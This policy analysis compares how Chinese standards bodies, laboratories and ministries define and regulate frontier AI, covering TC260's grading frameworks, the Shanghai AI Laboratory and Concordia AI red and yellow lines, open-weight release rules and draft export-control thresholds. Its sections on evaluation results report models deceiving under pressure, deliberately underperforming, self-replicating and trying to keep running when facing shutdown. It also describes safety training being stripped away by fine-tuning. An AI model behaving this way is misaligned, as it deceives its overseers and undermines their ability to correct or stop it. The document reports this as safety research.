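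"Level of intelligence" is best read as leaving room for a later capability test. A standards committee could define the upper levels by performance in cyberattack or biology tests without changing the three criteria. The result would still be only one part of the grade, and a limited use or a small number of users could offset a high score.

### Grading a triage assistant and a coding model

Two hypothetical systems show how much this matters. The first is a hospital triage assistant, a small model that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests how urgently they need a doctor. The second is a general coding model that writes software and can also find and exploit security flaws about as well as any model in the world.

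*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable Chinese definition for the frontier test. This voluntary document, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), applies to general-purpose models whose capabilities in risk-relevant domains "approach or match the current frontier". It covers only open-weight models, but the capability part of the definition can also apply to closed ones.

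The 2.0 grades in the table are estimates because the accounts by SESEC and by Sheehan and Singer include no weights for the three criteria.

| System and use | Application scenario | Level of intelligence | Scale | Likely 2.0 grade | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant in one hospital, with a nurse checking each result | Health care | Modest | Small | Moderate or considerable | No |
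| The same assistant across a province, with no nurse | Health care, with less human control | Modest ability, more autonomy | Large | Major | No |
| Coding model used by 200 of its developer's engineers | Ordinary software work | Very high | Small | Moderate or considerable | Yes |
| The same coding model with open weights | Almost any | Very high | Large and hard to count | Major or higher | Yes |

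The triage assistant could reach a high grade without any improvement in the model. A wrong answer in one hospital may delay treatment for a few patients, while the same error across a province could affect thousands. That difference in reach seems a sensible reason for stricter oversight, and a frontier test would not measure it.

While only 200 engineers use the coding model, the 2.0 criteria give a regulator little reason, apart from its level of intelligence, to treat it differently from other office software. But someone who stole it, or an employee who misused it, would have its full hacking ability. The frontier test identifies the model as soon as its developer measures that ability, so a regulator could ask for stronger security before release.

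Once the developer publishes the weights, the two approaches give similar answers, but the 2.0 grade may come too late. An open-weight model's scale is hard to estimate in advance and hard to measure afterwards because, as Tse and colleagues point out, developers can no longer observe how people use it. Developers also cannot withdraw the model, so a regulator who waits for evidence of wide use will be grading it when it is already beyond control.

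Tse and colleagues include deployment environment as one of four dimensions in their analysis, alongside the source of the threat, the capability that enables it and society's resilience. But they use capability to decide which models need this analysis at all. Framework 2.0 applies its three criteria together, so a highly capable model in a low-risk setting may never receive special attention.

### Grading in Framework 3.0

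TC260 released a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that this version places more emphasis on classification and grading and on matching safety measures to the level of risk.

The main structural addition in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is a framework for managing the risks of agents, which takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the grading principles. The preface, however, describes developments that would be natural reasons to single out the strongest models. It says that the planning, memory and reasoning of base large models (基础大模型) have continued to improve, connects AI with more automated and larger-scale cyberattacks, and says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升).

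This attention to agents follows the earlier preference for regulating what AI does. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡) says agents are getting attention because they can carry out tasks, and the effects can spread from computer systems to the physical world. An agent built on a modest model can cause such effects if it has access to the right equipment.

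Wen also explains that a non-binding framework can influence companies because regulators can measure them against it and those that follow it may gain customers' trust. A company would therefore be unwise to ignore its grade, though a low grade would not by itself put it in breach of any law.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025, shortly after Framework 2.0, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress brought AI into a binding law by amending the Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法), with effect from 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision.

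The clause has a higher legal rank than the Interim Measures but is much less specific about who must do what. It does not define AI or divide it into classes, and it sets no grades, thresholds or tests. It also does not specify which risks the state should monitor or which agency should do it. Its commitments bind only the state, so a developer cannot tell from Article 20 whether a particular model needs an assessment.

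Its practical value is as a legal basis for later rules. A ministry could cite "risk monitoring and assessment" to support a standard based on Framework 2.0, which combines setting, intelligence and scale, or equally to require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

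## 2025 and 2026: the frontier risk frameworks of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室), a state-backed research institute, and the safety organisation Concordia AI (安远AI) published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (前沿人工智能风险管理框架) in July 2025, around that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The framework set warning levels and had a companion set of tests. TC260's earlier AI Safety Governance Framework listed many of the same dangers but came with no tests for them.

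The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen (周伯文), had presented the idea behind it at the 2024 conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference describes his "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, along the diagonal of a graph of one against the other. Zhou also suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits.

### Which models version 1.0 covers

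Concordia AI describes version 1.0 as "a guideline for general-purpose AI model developers" to manage potentially severe risks from their models. It therefore covers general-purpose models that could cause severe harm, whether or not they rank among the best. The companion technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), likewise describes frontier risks as high-severity risks associated with general-purpose AI models.

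The Shanghai framework is closer to Anderljung and colleagues' test of danger than to Bletchley's comparison with the best current models. It therefore still covers a model that has fallen behind its rivals, as long as that model could do severe harm.

The Chinese and English titles match word for word, and both can mean either a framework for the risks of frontier AI or a framework for frontier risks from AI. The scope sentence is harder to translate because 通用人工智能 can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence", as it can in the unofficial Bletchley translation. A reader who took the second meaning would think the guideline was for the few companies trying to build human-level AI, but the English sentence addresses every developer of a general-purpose model. A translator can avoid this ambiguity by writing 通用型人工智能, "AI of the general-purpose type".

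### Six stages, two lines and three factors

A developer who follows the framework goes through six stages: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Tse and colleagues, whose open-weight framework has the same six stages, explain each one. The developer first identifies ways in which a model could cause severe harm, and then sets boundaries for unacceptable risk. In the analysis stage, the developer tests the model for signs that it is nearing those boundaries, from before training until after release. In the evaluation stage, the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and the zone determines which safeguards the model needs. Governance consists of the committees, audits and disclosures used to check whether the developer did all this properly.

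A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning of one. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend development or deployment until the risk has fallen enough.

The framework bases the lines for each danger on how the harm could come about. It considers the deployment environment (where and under what controls the model runs), the threat source (who or what sets off the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do). For example, if the unacceptable outcome is a long regional power cut, the threat source might be a criminal gang, and the deployment environment an unmonitored AI agent with network access. The enabling capability might be turning a software flaw into a working attack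 without human help. If the gang already has everything else it needs, that capability is the bottleneck, and a test of it would make a useful yellow line.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts severe risks into four domains by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operators' errors or a model's misjudgement. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it.

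The framework therefore considers the setting, as TC260's grading system does, as well as the model's capabilities. Tests also can't measure the red lines directly. A laboratory can measure whether a model is able to attack a simulated network, but it can't observe a regional power cut before one happens, so any finding that no model has crossed a red line depends partly on judgement about attackers and defences.

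The risks covered overlap with those in foreign frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers' frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. The Shanghai tests have no separate area for radiological or nuclear threats, but they include persuasion, which several foreign developers added to their frameworks only in 2025.

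### The tests of July 2025

Chen and colleagues posted their results on 22 July 2025, four days before the conference opened. Eight of the 18 models they tested were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the others came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

The models differed widely in ability. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, an updated DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini each scored 86.7 percent, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models scored 6.7 percent. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, o4-mini scored 61.2 percent and the smallest Llama 4.9 percent. The paper includes small models to show how risk varies with scale, which is a good reason to test them. But it calls the whole set "recent frontier AI models", and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters would not have met the Bletchley definition in 2025.

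| Risk area | What the tests looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Security puzzles and simulated attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and laboratory troubleshooting | The authors could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
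| Strategic deception and scheming | False statements under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Pursuit of hidden aims during development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Ability to set up a working copy without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

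No model reached a red line in any area. Chen and colleagues also score most of the tests out of six, with higher scores meaning greater risk. Uncontrolled AI research scored one, the two cyber tests and the test of dishonesty under pressure each scored two, and persuasion scored three. In biology, hazardous knowledge scored three and laboratory troubleshooting scored two.

In the biological and chemical tests, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, but they did not find that the models had crossed it. They wanted more detailed study of how an attacker would proceed before making a stronger claim. Collusion has no zone because it arises between several agents, so the risk cannot be judged from one model's capability alone.

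The persuasion result calls for controlled deployment under the yellow zone, which is difficult for open-weight models. Thirteen of the 18 models had open weights, and their developers could not control copies that people had already downloaded. Newer models tended to have lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, so the problem was likely to grow.

### What changed in version 1.5

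In February 2026 the laboratory updated the technical report, but not the framework itself. For the update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, this time from six developers, and the others included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The smallest had 27 billion parameters, so this set was closer to what most people would call frontier models.

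The update is meant to take account of better reasoning, the spread of autonomous agents and the growing use of open models. In late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The update covers five of the seven areas and leaves out new work on biological and chemical risks and on collusion.

**Cyber offence.** The team added 17 complex scenarios to its simulated attacks, for a total of 32 environments. In a separate set of security puzzles, models quickly solved the easy and medium ones but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also recovered poorly from their own errors. These limits apply to models available by the end of January 2026 and may no longer hold. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in August that risk indices on the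 organisation's own monitoring platform had risen severalfold.

Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation. Training models to resist manipulation reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62.36 percent without harming their general abilities.

**Deception.** A model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when 1 to 5 percent of its training data was flawed. Reducing the share of flawed data improved honesty only slightly.

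**Uncontrolled research and development.** Some agents add to their own memory and tools as they work. The team found that these agents can pick up unsafe habits, and that written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

New self-replication tests placed agents in scenarios where computing resources were short or where they faced shutdown. The tests showed dangerous failures both in how agents acquired resources and in how they tried to keep running.

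The summary table in the first report, from 2025, has a column of risk zones, which is the report's most useful feature for a regulator. Liu and colleagues leave this column out of the corresponding table in version 1.5. Someone comparing the two tables can see which tests are new, but not whether the newer models as a group have moved from green to yellow.

### Frontier risk in Beijing

A Beijing group also uses the term, but more broadly. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call their set of tests a "frontier risk evaluation and governance framework". Several of them work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and many at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

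Their tests cover 94 kinds of risk under 20 headings. Seven headings concern fundamental safety, including privacy, hate and false information. Five concern newer problems, such as dangerous scientific knowledge, robots and catastrophic loss of control. Eight concern particular fields, such as health care and finance. The group tested 22 models, both directly and with five methods of bypassing their safeguards.

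Nearly all the models did well on ordinary content and in the industry tests, but much worse on autonomous action, science, robots, social manipulation and catastrophic risks. Tong and colleagues suggest this is because developers have had longer to define and train against harmful content. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a more capable version of V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary version on several measures.

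The benchmark paper cites the Shanghai tests as one of several serious earlier efforts, but it criticizes existing benchmarks for concentrating on known hazards. In its own scheme, the "frontier risk" of its title covers everything from insults to human extinction. The scheme applies to what the paper alternately calls "frontier AI" and "mainstream advanced large models", without a boundary between the two. The benchmark is good evidence that Chinese researchers outside Shanghai use the frontier vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they agree on which models are frontier models.

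### Framework 2.0

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it kept the six stages and the red and yellow lines. The main difference appears to be how it groups the risks. Version 1.0 listed uncontrolled AI research, deception and self-replication separately. The red lines in version 2.0 cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

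The new arrangement fits the idea of a red line better. A model that deceives a tester has not yet caused a catastrophe, but deception could contribute to a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system. Tse and colleagues do not list collusion, which had no zone in 2025, among the red-line areas.

For models in the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on user identity checks, filters on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. A developer can do all three while it hosts the model, but none of them works once anyone can download the weights.

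### The frontier definition for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI addressed this gap in their open-weight framework of November 2026, which covers models that approach or match the current frontier in risk-relevant domains. "Frontier" here describes a model's position relative to other models, as at Bletchley, whereas version 1.0 had used the word for severe risks. The comparison covers only dangerous abilities, so an open model that is mediocre at mathematics but close to the best at hacking would fall within the definition, while a model that excels at translation but knows little about biology or hacking would not.

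The word "approach" matters because many Chinese open models have been slightly behind the best closed ones, and a definition that required models to match the frontier could leave out most of them. Tse and colleagues keep the scope narrow to avoid burdening the wider open-source community. But they do not say how close to the frontier a model must come, and they name no test score or amount of training compute, so a developer near the boundary has little help in deciding whether the definition covers its model.

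### Why the warning level is lower for open weights

Under the open-weight framework, a downloadable model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than one available only through an API. Tse and colleagues base this on the three factors of the Shanghai framework and a fourth, societal resilience.

The frameworks begin with the deployment environment. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, filter answers and close accounts, so some dangerous requests fail even if the model could answer them. After an open release, the model may run anywhere, including places with no oversight.

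The framework also covers a wider range of threat sources, distinguishing ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users, so a test of what ordinary users could do alone would miss much of the danger.

Capability also has to be measured differently for open models. A developer can test a hosted model with its safeguards working, but the relevant measure for an open model is the most capability a well-resourced team could get out of the weights after further training. Suppose a yellow line stands at 50 points on a hypothetical hacking test, and removing the safeguards typically adds 25 points. An open model that scores 25 as released could then reach the line once someone removes its safeguards, so 25 is the sensible trigger. Tse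 and colleagues cite research in which this gap widens as models get larger, which would lower the trigger further for the largest models.

Considerable evidence shows that safeguards are easy to remove. Attackers can undo safety training with a few harmful examples. Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, but researchers have defeated leading methods by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is more durable, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

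Resilience offsets the other three factors. Defenders can also use open weights to find flaws and build protections on their own machines. The threshold is crossed when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb, so better defences could justify a higher threshold. The authors add that fine-tuning and running the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, which limits how many people can misuse them.

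They also want developers to compare each release with what is already available. An open model adds little risk if people can already do the same things cheaply with existing tools. So a release that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs much less.

This comparison can make the overall approach less cautious. If the best closed models improve quickly, an open model whose dangerous abilities have not changed could move from the strictest treatment to the lightest within a year. Tse and colleagues recognise a related problem, that each release in a series can look acceptable while the total risk rises substantially. They ask developers to review the trend periodically but set no limit on it.

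The framework gives each zone its own kind of release:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the full weights, provided that even maliciously modified versions would pose an acceptable risk.
- **Yellow:** the developer should release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer the model through an API while it considers publishing the weights.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release. If the danger comes to light afterwards, only others in the ecosystem, such as hosting sites, can still reduce it.

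The authors leave out loss-of-control risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make these risks worse than closed weights do. They say they will add them if the evidence changes. Their view is debatable for self-replication, since a system whose weights are public would not have to break into its developer's computers to get a copy of itself.

### Who follows the frameworks

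All of these documents are voluntary. A developer that kept selling a red-zone model would be ignoring the framework, but the framework doesn't empower any authority to stop it.

There is little sign of formal adoption. A publications page at Tsinghua University describes the July 2025 technical report by Chen and colleagues as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name them. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and none was Chinese. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, which included publishing such policies.

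Z.AI, which co-wrote the open-weight framework, is a partial exception. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the company cited dual-use risks and let vetted security partners test the model first. It then widened access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. Some of them work for Z.AI, so this is partly the company's own account.

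No Chinese regulator is known to have cited the Shanghai red or yellow lines in a rule. The closest to an official endorsement came from Huo Fupeng (霍福鹏), who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission. Concordia AI reported that he called the 45-degree law a leading domestic example of frontier safety thinking at the 2025 conference. China Daily also quoted a commentary on the CAC's website in which Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, praised TC260's framework for aiming to keep AI under human control. He was explaining TC260's framework, so the commentary does not show that the regulator adopted the laboratory's own.

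### A domestic category or a message abroad

These frameworks seem to be aimed mainly at foreign readers. The technical reports are in English, cite Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the idea of frontier risk, and end their summaries with a call for collective action. The laboratory is also a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. As a member, the laboratory needs to use terms that those institutes recognise.

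A November 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, which *AI Safety in China #24* covered, fits the same reading. It proposed a framework, centred on the United Nations, for managing frontier risks. The industry alliance's commitments, revised in July 2025, are aimed more at Chinese companies and mention risks in "frontier fields" without defining them.

The laboratory gave the framework a Chinese title and tested eight Chinese models in each round, which the aim of reaching foreign readers does not fully explain. Concordia AI went on to run a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched a second version in July 2026, and reported the following month that several models had crossed a key threshold. It would have had little reason to publish that result if its only aim were to reassure foreigners. Officials and their advisers have also been discussing the dangers at home. At the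 2025 conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The evidence that China has its own category of frontier risk is strong for researchers and much weaker for companies and regulators. Chinese laboratories have a working category, with tests and warning lines, even if they disagree about which models belong in it. The best evidence among developers is that Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of what the model could do. Z.AI is not typical, though, because it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its former name, Zhipu, and helped write the open-weight framework.

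## 2026: officials speak of frontier models and an export list sets thresholds

### Officials' choice of words

In July 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, held a seminar on the risks of 前沿人工智能 (frontier AI). The seminar linked the term with danger, but it was an international event, like the Shanghai forum of July 2024, so it is weak evidence of the language Chinese regulators use in rules.

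A CAC briefing on 1 September might be better evidence, but it is unclear whether Wang Lihong, who spoke there, used 前沿模型 (frontier model). We can't tell from an English account, because a translator may render 先进模型 ("advanced models") as "frontier models", much as one used "frontier" for "new field" in the 2025 Action Plan.

In an article that September, Chen Yixin (陈一新), the minister of state security, used the ordinary term 大模型 (large model) for Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Mythos was among the strongest models in the world, and its developer would call it a frontier model. Chen's ministry handles counter-intelligence, so he had little reason to use 大模型 as promotional language. Officials can evidently use the term for a powerful foreign system when discussing national security, without needing 前沿 (frontier).

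In May, the government issued a policy on AI agents (智能体). The policy is about a type of application, so it resembles the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis more than it does a rule about the strongest models.

Two press stories in July pointed towards stricter control. One described tougher official review of models before release. It relied on unnamed sources, so it is best read as a claim about what officials were considering, not evidence of a rule. In the other, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had been consulting large AI and semiconductor companies about new export controls. That report proved accurate. When MOFCOM published its proposal in October, its spokesperson said the ministry had listened to the main companies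 beforehand.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes additions to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录). The technology news site IT之家 (2026) reported that the ministries wanted to add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Among the AI technologies, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence.

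The catalogue is much older than the idea of controlling AI models. It has two parts, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 edition. Companies may not export the technologies in one part under any circumstances. The other, much longer part lists technologies whose export is "restricted", and other laws describe how officials review applications to export them. The 2025 edition added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries.

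Recent additions to the catalogue have mostly concerned fields in which China dominates world production, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes the catalogue as a set of dependencies that China could use as leverage. Controls on software also had a precedent in 2020, when, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), China added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold to an American company.

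MOFCOM described the new proposal as routine and not aimed at any particular country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors disagreed, telling The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance" because it covered industries in which China holds a growing advantage. Both descriptions are partly right, since revising the catalogue is routine but large models had not been on it before.

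The ministries took comments until 15 November. Law-firm guides published later that week still described the additions as proposals, but they were written before the deadline, so they do not show whether the ministries have since adopted the list or changed its figures. The thresholds below come from the October draft.

### The entry on large models

The entry that matters most for frontier AI controls the core technology of a large model. According to ChinaTalk, this includes the model's weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code and architecture design, as well as methods for making training more efficient and running the finished model faster. A company could therefore need a licence to send its training code to a foreign partner even if it kept the weights in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to check whether they are supplying any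 of these parts separately, not only whether they are delivering a complete model.

The entry applies to a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- **Training compute:** its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations to train it.
- **Parameters:** it has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Capability:** its capability has reached a "globally leading level" (能力达到全球领先水平), which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

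The compute figure also appears in some American rules, and MOFCOM said it had referred to international practice. The threshold would have had no effect on Chinese developers when the draft came out. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October 2026. Epoch AI, an American research institute that tracks AI models, estimated the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. These are outside estimates, and a company may know that its own model's true figure is higher or lower.

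The parameter condition already covers several models. Epoch AI's records, cited by ChinaTalk, include four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and the Science and Technology Daily called it the largest open-source model in the world when Moonshot released it in July. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI had no model above 2 trillion, but each had at least one close to or above 1 trillion, so their next releases could easily cross the threshold.

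The two figures differ so much in their effect because of how Chinese companies build models. Many are short of advanced chips, so they have turned to mixture-of-experts designs, which can have very many parameters and still need fairly little computation. ChinaTalk argues that total parameters are therefore a better indicator of the Chinese frontier than training compute. That is true for today's leading models, but developers can choose how many parameters a model has. If the final rule keeps the 2 trillion figure, a company that wants to avoid licensing could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer.

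### Whether the training data matter

Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on sensitive Chinese data. The Straits Times described the proposal as restricting the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. Important data (重要数据) is a category in Chinese data law for information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked.

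The legal analyses of the annex contradict this account. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a guide from an international law firm, lists two separate items: large models that companies offer as services after training them on important data, and the core technology of models that meet the compute, parameter or ranking condition. The press may have combined the two items because they are listed so close together.

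Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the clearest reason for treating the entries on important data and core technology separately. The entry on important data has two exceptions. A company can rely on the first if it has taken the necessary security measures and the important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, did not substantially improve the developer's core research ability in the field concerned, and cannot be reproduced in the model's output. The second covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The firm points out that these exceptions apply only to the entry on important data, so a model that qualifies for one can still fall under the entry on core technology. This point would make little sense if a model had to satisfy both entries before either applied.

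The conditions on compute, parameters and ranking therefore apply whatever data the developer used. A company that trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters entirely on public web pages would need a licence to send the weights abroad under the two law firms' reading, but not under the reading in The Straits Times.

The separate data entry depends on what a model was trained on, so it can cover a small model. A power company might train a model with 7 billion parameters on confidential plans of the electricity grid. If those plans count as important data and make up a large part of the training set, the model would be subject to export licensing, even though it has less than half a percent of the parameters needed for the other entry. If the plans were core data (核心数据), the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, the draft would ban the export. The model's weights are sensitive, even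 though it isn't frontier AI, because someone might be able to extract the grid plans from them.

The 0.1 percent exception may also allow more data than it seems to. If officials count in tokens, a training set of 10 trillion tokens could include 10 billion tokens of important data, as long as the model met the other requirements.

### A model that passes one threshold and misses another

A worked example shows how the two numerical conditions diverge. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B suggests a model of this shape. Assume, for the sake of the example, that its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where N counts only the active parameters, the training compute is:

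6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The model exceeds the parameter threshold by 400 billion parameters, but its initial training used only about 17 percent of the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its developer would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The compute estimate leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Those stages would have to use almost five times as much compute as the initial training for the total to reach the threshold.

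| Hypothetical model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 30 trillion | 1.7 × 10^25 | Parameters only |
| The same size, with every parameter active | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 30 trillion | 4.3 × 10^26 | Both |
| Smaller, with every parameter active | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Compute only |
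| Slightly smaller mixture of experts | 1.9 trillion | 95 billion | 30 trillion | 1.7 × 10^25 | Neither |

The first and last models in the table use the same amount of computation, and their abilities might be hard to tell apart. But only one would need a licence, unless the other ranked in the top ten.

This pattern could last for some time. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. A 10-trillion-parameter model with about 4 percent of its parameters active, the same share as in the example, would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens. It would miss the compute threshold despite having five times as many parameters as the draft requires.

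The parameter condition therefore largely determines which models the list covers, so the method of counting matters. ChinaTalk takes the figure to mean total parameters. If officials counted active parameters instead, the 2.4-trillion-parameter model would be far below the threshold.

### A place in the top ten

The ranking condition is the only one of the three that measures performance, and it is also the vaguest. As ChinaTalk quotes it, the note refers to public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms (国内外主流测评机构，大规模产业平台). It lists overall performance, specialised abilities, global call volume (全球调用量), safety performance and training efficiency, and ends with 等 ("and so on").

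The note does not name a ranking body. Evaluators use different tests and scoring methods and often disagree. In 2023, CAICT gave the example of a model that came tenth on one leaderboard and near the top of another. Under this note, such a split would be a legal problem because the company would not know which result counted. ChinaTalk thinks a place in the top ten on any single measure, even a narrow one, could be enough.

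Some of the measures have little to do with how powerful a model is. Call volume is the number of times other software uses a model, so it partly reflects price and convenience. A cheap, modest model that thousands of companies use for customer service could rank in the top ten for call volume and fiftieth in mathematics. A developer scores well on training efficiency by getting good results from little computing power. Knowing how to do that may be valuable to a competitor, but it does not make the finished model dangerous. If the aim is to control dangerous systems, the safety measure is even stranger, because a model could become subject to licensing by ranking among the ten safest in the world.

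A model can also start or stop meeting the condition as competing models are released or withdrawn. Akin notes that the ranking applies at the time of export. If a company signs a contract in March to deliver a model's weights in June, the model could rank twelfth at signing but tenth on delivery because two competitors have withdrawn their models. The company would then need a licence, even though the weights had not changed. More often, new models push older ones down the list, so a model that needs a licence in January may not need one by the summer.

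A ranking also doesn't measure how capable a model is. A top-ten rule separates the tenth model from the eleventh on a trivial difference if twenty models are almost equally good. If one model is far ahead of the rest, the rule still includes nine others that may be much weaker. The Bletchley definition is also relative, but it depends on whether a model matches the most advanced ones, not on how many others are ahead of it.

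A ranking based on public evaluations cannot identify an unreleased model that nobody outside the company has tested, because the model has no public score or call volume. The compute and parameter conditions can still cover it, since the developer knows both figures without an outside test. This is a good reason to keep numerical thresholds alongside the ranking, even though they are poor measures of ability.

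MOFCOM has promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. If it does, the numerical thresholds will change too, but only when officials revise them. Companies can plan around a threshold revised every year or two more easily than around a leaderboard that changes weekly.

### What counts as an export

The entry applies only when restricted technology leaves China, as MOFCOM's spokesperson explained in a Q&A that IT之家 (2026) reprinted in Chinese. The ministry added that most AI technology would remain free to export.

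| How a company offers a restricted model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign users call the model through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs the model itself | Export that needs a licence |
| The Chinese company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but automatic licensing may apply |
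| The company publishes the weights as open source | Export, but automatic licensing may apply |
| The technology is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The treatment of API access depends on whether technology is transferred. A foreign customer who sends a question to a server in China receives an answer but does not acquire the weights or source code. Jincheng Tongda & Neal adds that a company can still export controlled technology alongside such a service, for example by giving the customer technical documents or model files to help with integration.

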